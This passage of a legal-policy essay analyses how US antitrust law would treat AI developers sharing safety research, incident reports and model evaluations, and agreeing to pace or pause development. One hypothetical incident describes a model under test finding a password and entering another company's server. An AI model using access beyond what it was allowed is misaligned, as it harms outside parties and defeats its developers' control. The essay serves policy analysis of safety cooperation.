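Company lawyers' records would be the most direct evidence. If developers logged engineers' requests to share something with a rival, the log would show how many the lawyers refused and why. Companies are unlikely to publish confidential legal advice, but an outside auditor could collect totals from the forum's six members. If the lawyers had cited antitrust law in 30 of 40 refusals, the case for a safe harbor would be much stronger, but an exemption would change little if they had mostly cited trade secrets.

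The lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity act offer another test. If legal protection matters, the forum's members should have shared fewer addresses of attackers' servers during the lapses, because the act covers those, but about as many training methods as before, because the act probably never covered them. The forum could check this in its own records. A drop in shared addresses would not prove antitrust law was the reason, because the act also protects companies from some other kinds of liability.

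New DOJ guidance on distillation would be a cleaner test, because it would reduce the antitrust risk without affecting trade secrets, rivalry or other liability. If the forum's members began to discuss countermeasures within a few weeks, antitrust law would probably have been the obstacle. If they stayed silent, supporters of an exemption would need another explanation for the silence. The *Buist* lawsuit increased the legal risk, but its effect will be hard to isolate because it came soon after a series of accidents that gave developers new reasons to talk.

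## How the law would treat research, incident reports, evaluations and pacing

In *Gypsum*, the Supreme Court told judges to assess exchanges of information by looking at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The industry's structure counts against the leading AI developers whatever they share, because there are so few of them. The legality of a safety exchange therefore depends mostly on what information they share and whether they also promise one another anything.

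Whether developers share a research draft or agree on a delay, a lawyer would ask what they exchange and what it reveals about prices, capabilities or release dates. The lawyer would also ask what harm and benefit would probably follow, and whether a narrower exchange would work just as well.

### A safety technique shared before publication

Suppose a developer finds a way to remove information about how to produce nerve agents from a model without making the model worse at ordinary chemistry. The developer plans to publish a paper in three months but sends the draft and the code to three rivals now.

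The draft contains no prices or launch plans, though it could reveal some by accident. If the researchers tried the method on an unreleased model, their charts may show how good that model is at chemistry. A table of training costs could show what the developer pays for computing power.

The draft itself seems unlikely to harm competition. The rivals cannot use it to coordinate prices, and they would get the method in three months anyway. The most plausible complaint would come from a start-up that never received the draft and had to sell a less safe model in the meantime. The developer could prevent this by sending the draft to any company that agreed to keep it confidential.

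A plaintiff might ask why the developer did not publish the paper immediately. The developer could reasonably answer that rivals' engineers may discover that attackers can reverse the method, and that it is better to learn this before publication. The developer can also repeat its tests on a model already on the market and give the extra computing cost as a percentage instead of in dollars. With those changes, the exchange carries very little antitrust risk.

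The risk grows if the developers attach conditions. If all four agree not to advertise the method or charge extra for it, they have stopped competing on safety, and they could have shared the research without that promise. A duty to share every later improvement is harder to judge. It would stop a company from taking the method and giving nothing back, but it would also weaken each company's reason to invest in a better method.

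### An incident report within two days

On a Monday, a model under test finds a password and uses it to enter another company's server. By Wednesday, its developer has sent five rivals a report on how the model found the password, which safeguard failed and what they should check.

Courts are usually more suspicious of rivals sharing recent information than old information. Recent news of a flaw differs from a recent price, though, because a rival that reads the report can fix the same flaw the next day without leaving any customer worse off.

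The report does reveal that one of the developer's models can break into a server and needs repairs. Rivals who expected a launch next month may guess that it will be delayed and slow their own work. But they would also have to check their own models for the same fault, which might use up much of the extra time.

The developer can reduce this risk by sending the information in two parts. The first message would contain only the technical facts, which would give the other engineers everything they need in the first two days. This message would fit the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats fairly well. A fuller analysis could follow after the repair, when the developer may be able to publish it.

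Replies to an incident report could carry more legal risk than the report itself. A rival can safely reply that it has fixed the same flaw, but if it says it will delay its own model until the sender is ready, a plaintiff could present the message as evidence of a pacing agreement. A sensible rule for the channel would allow technical questions and prohibit any discussion of schedules.

### Mutual testing of unreleased models

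Two developers each plan to release a model in about eight weeks. Each gives the other's safety testers access to its model for two weeks, and the testers report what they find.

When a developer tests a rival's model, access to the model itself reveals commercial information. Within an hour, a tester can learn how well the model writes software, and the speed of its answers gives some idea of what it costs to run. A nearly finished model also suggests that its launch is close. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of this problem in 2025 by testing only models that customers could already use.

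A developer that finds its rival's model weaker than expected might launch later or charge more, which would hurt customers. If the rival's model is stronger than expected, the developer might hurry to improve its own, which could help customers, but it might also cut its safety tests short. A court would have to weigh the possible harm against the benefit of outside testing, which can find dangerous flaws before the public gets the model.

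Waiting until after release would remove most of the antitrust risk but also most of the benefit. Limiting who learns the results would be better. The developers could name the testers in advance, keep the results from product and sales staff, and promise to use the findings only for safety. A court would probably treat that promise as an ancillary restraint. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also allows for restrictions that members reasonably need to protect confidential information.

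A tester who returns to product work the following week will still remember what the rival's model could do, so each company should keep its testers off competing products until the launch. Even with these precautions, the risk is moderate, and higher than the risk of sharing a research draft or an incident report.

### Sending the models to an independent evaluator

The two developers could instead give their models to an independent evaluator, which would run the tests and return only limited results. Neither company's staff would use the other's model. However, Mekki argued in 2023 that competitors can learn the same things from an intermediary as from one another.

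Her criticism rules out a design in which the evaluator returns average scores. If two developers take a test of hacking ability and the average is 70, a developer that scored 60 can work out that its rival scored 80. With five developers, it could work out only that the other four averaged 72.5. But if next month's average is 78 and its own score has not changed, its rivals have gained 40 points between them, so at least one of them has probably built a much stronger model.

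Instead of returning averages, the evaluator could give each developer full results for its own model and tell the others only about flaws that their models may share, without naming the source. An evaluator that followed these rules would send rivals far less detail than Agri Stats sent to meat processors. Mekki objected to what competitors learn through an intermediary, so strictly limiting what the evaluator returns is a good answer to that objection.

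Some information would still leak. If only three companies could have built a model that writes a working computer virus, each would learn something about the other two from a warning about such a model. The evaluator could leave out whether the model is already on the market, which would make it harder to guess whose it is.

Lawyers also worry about hub-and-spoke conspiracies. Mondaq's *Agentic AI* describes these as separate agreements between one central party (the hub) and several competitors (the spokes) that help the competitors reach an agreement among themselves (the rim). Without a rim, the arrangement has traditionally been legal. Hiring the same evaluator does not by itself create a rim between two developers, but it might exist if they agreed with each other on what to do when a model fails.

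Steptoe's *Antitrust and AI Agreements Beyond Price Fixing* warns that a shared AI tool can also act as a hub if competitors feed it confidential information and its outputs effectively reveal their strategies. An evaluator would run this risk if it used one AI system to examine every developer's models and advised each developer on whether it was ready to launch. The evaluator should keep each client's data separate and give no advice on launch timing.

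The evaluator's independence also matters, since a firm that depends on fees from developers may be tempted to tell them what they want to know about one another. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also questions the independence of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and says it takes no money from AI companies, because of ties between one of its funders and Anthropic. These complaints are mainly about whether the evaluators will be tough on Anthropic. For antitrust purposes, a published rule on what the evaluator may pass on would matter more than its reputation.

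An independent evaluator may miss flaws that a rival's specialists would catch. The developers could partly make up for this by sharing their own tests with the evaluator, which would keep much of the benefit of mutual testing at a lower legal risk.

### The engineers who defended a ban on bidding

Developers that share a technique, an incident report or test results remain free to build and sell what they like, but they give up some of that freedom if they agree on a delay. Their main defense would be that the delay protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

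The society's code of ethics barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. A city that wanted a bridge had to pick an engineer by reputation and then negotiate a fee. If they could not agree, the city had to drop that engineer before negotiating with another, so it could never compare two prices. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to offer careless work at low prices, endangering public safety.

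Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He was willing to assume that competition sometimes encourages bad behavior, but Congress had chosen competition when it passed the act, and he did not think judges could reopen that decision industry by industry. He also thought that competition generally improves safety and quality as well as price. Under the rule of reason, defendants may therefore justify a restriction by arguing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

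The society also defended itself on free speech grounds. According to MTSU's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Court held that neither the First Amendment nor the right of association prevented the government from limiting agreements that might suppress trade. Four AI companies could not defend a binding agreement to slow development as a joint expression of opinion, although an executive at any of them can publish an essay in favor of slowing down.

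The ruling stopped the society from prohibiting members who wished to bid competitively on price, but did not require anyone to do so, as Quinn (1980) explained to fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*. The Court left the society free to seek approval for a narrower rule aimed at deceptively low bids. Engineers could also still share a better way to calculate how much weight a bridge can carry, since that improves their work and leaves clients free to compare prices.

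The same distinction separates most safety exchanges from a pacing agreement. Developers who share a filter for dangerous questions improve their products and can still compete for each other's customers. But an agreement not to release a better model until June is an agreement not to compete in one respect, even if the developers use the time to build the filter.

Some agreements fall between a shared evaluation standard and an agreement on pacing. If four developers promise to run the same security test before every launch, they have set a standard of quality, and each can still work as fast as it likes. If they promise that the test will last at least 90 days, they have also agreed on a minimum delay, and they would need to show that a sound test takes that long.

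### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described pacing as ensuring that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He did not ask for a halt to training. He thought calls to slow down in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

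His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
- **Democratic coordination.** Leading developers in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

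Anthropic committed to the first step by itself, and Holland & Knight points out that this step does not require coordination between competitors. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The third step is mainly a matter for governments. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a "speed limit" on models that improve themselves.

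The second step causes the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, possibly including antitrust waivers. It is unclear what he wanted a waiver to cover. The Indian Express quoted him as requesting one for "certain kinds of safety conversations", while Miller understood him to want rivals to be allowed to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Engineers probably need no waiver to discuss a security flaw, but executives discussing how fast they will all develop new models are much closer to the conduct that Section 1 prohibits.

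The legal risk also depends on the form of the limit. Holland & Knight describes one version as a checkpoint, under which a model that can do something dangerous, such as exploit software flaws on its own, must pass certain safety tests before its developer goes further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use, the way they structure training runs or their use of AI to build better AI. A cap on computing power would be relatively easy to verify, but it looks very much like a production quota. A checkpoint would be easier to defend, because a developer that meets the standard sooner can move ahead sooner.

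### An agreement to delay training or release

Suppose four developers agree not to train a model above a certain size until all four have passed the same security test. Each sends the others a monthly report on its use of computing power so that they can check for cheating.

These reports would reveal more about future products than the other exchanges. A developer would know how much its rivals were investing, how close they were to the limit and roughly when they could launch. Customers would wait longer for better models, and none of the four would have to worry that another would get ahead. The benefit could also be very large if the security test stopped criminals from stealing a model they could use to attack hospitals or power grids.

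The developers could keep part of that benefit with a narrower arrangement in which they share the security test, publish their results and each decide when to train. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement that "we will collectively slow capability development" with one that "we will jointly invest in safety research while independently determining our development timelines". Under the second kind of agreement, a company can still skip the test and gain a few months on its rivals, which is why Amodei wants limits.

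*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a more targeted scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer pauses work on it. The other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models. Researchers then study the danger and add safeguards, and everyone resumes once safety thresholds are met. Such a pause would be shorter than a general freeze and would have a specific cause. But a company would still have to stop work when a competitor's model failed, even if its own had not.

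Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees little antitrust risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause. A contract among the developers would be much riskier, because a court could see it as a plain restriction of output and apply the per se rule. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor would be more defensible, but they would still make one company's output depend on another's test. Each developer would also have little reason to sign unless it expected its rivals to sign, and a court might infer from that expectation an agreement among the developers themselves, which is the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

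He points out that a pause works only if the companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish anyone who breaks it, and that those steps would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A loose understanding would be harder to prove, but the developers would have less reason to trust it.

Holland & Knight also doubts that safety could justify an agreement whose only purpose is to slow production. It cites a 1990 Supreme Court decision about lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants and refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court applied the per se rule, even though better pay might have helped the defendants as well as the lawyers.

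Developers could try to avoid the per se rule by citing a 1984 case on college football. The Supreme Court declined to apply the rule to limits on televised games because teams cannot play one another without some agreement. Felstead suggests that an independent auditor with objective tests could help developers make a comparable argument. The comparison is not very close, because a company can train and sell a model without any agreement with its rivals. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which had imposed the limits, also lost under the rule of reason.

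Under that rule, *Professional Engineers* would weigh against the developers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But unsafe buildings and bridges also endanger people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still rejected the society's defense. The developers would do better to argue that a delay gives customers a more reliable product, or that people will buy more AI services if they trust them. A court could count these as benefits to competition, though it would want evidence that they outweigh the harm from the delay.

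In November 2026, most members of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed an exemption for slowing new capabilities. One respondent thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a "slippery slope". A third argued that major developers had shown they lack the incentive to prevent the risks, and that the government should regulate them in advance.

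The panel's answers are closer to Felstead's analysis than they first appear. Most respondents were thinking of cooperation narrow enough to be judged under the rule of reason, while Felstead was asking about a pause that would bind every leading developer. The rule of reason would probably allow a shared test or a short delay that a joint project needs. It is much less likely to allow a promise not to train larger models, and no agency guidance could prevent a private lawsuit over one. The *Buist* plaintiffs have sued over an alleged slowdown far vaguer than such a promise.

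### Independent decisions and government rules

Developers can slow down without an agreement. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An agreed delay of the same length would affect Anthropic's customers in the same way, but if Anthropic chose this one alone, it does not violate Section 1, and its rivals are free to use those weeks to catch up.

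A company that offers to slow down if its rivals do takes more legal risk than one that announces its own delay and gives its own reasons. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If the others accepted, in words or by their conduct, a plaintiff could argue that the companies had made an agreement.

An older example is OpenAI's promise, in its charter, to stop competing with and start assisting any other safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence. The term means, roughly, an AI system that outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing on its own. But Felstead notes that it would presumably need the other developer's consent to start assisting, and the two would then have an agreement under which one of them stops competing.

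If Congress required every developer to stop at a certain threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Developers can generally lobby for it together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government from antitrust liability since 1961.

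In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in this direction, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and block the training or deployment of models that passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If Congress passed it, developers would not need to agree on the pace among themselves.

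In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that passing laws takes time and that companies should voluntarily work together on standards in the meantime. A voluntary standard has no legal force, even if government officials welcome it. The White House accord that companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. If the signatories went beyond it and promised one another to limit training, they could not say that the government had required them to.

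A government rule could still burden start-ups more than large developers, as critics of an exemption warn. That burden would not make compliance an antitrust violation, but it is a reason for Congress to write the rule carefully, perhaps by applying it only to the most capable models.

Agency guidance would help most with exchanges that courts would probably allow anyway. A pacing agreement needs an act of Congress because the developers' main risk is that a court would find the agreement illegal.

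| Case | Legal risk today | Protection that would change it most |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technique shared before publication | Very low, unless the developers also limit how they sell or advertise it | Agency guidance that covers AI safety research |
| Incident report within two days | Low, if it contains technical facts and no launch plans | An update of the 2014 statement to cover AI incidents |
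| Mutual testing of unreleased models | Moderate, because testers learn what a rival is about to sell | Notification under the cooperative research act, which limits damages, and a business review letter |
| The same testing through an independent evaluator | Low to moderate, depending on what the evaluator sends back | A business review letter that approves written limits on the results |
| Agreement to delay training or release | High, and possibly illegal per se | A law that requires the delay, or a statutory exemption such as the Banks-Schiff bill |
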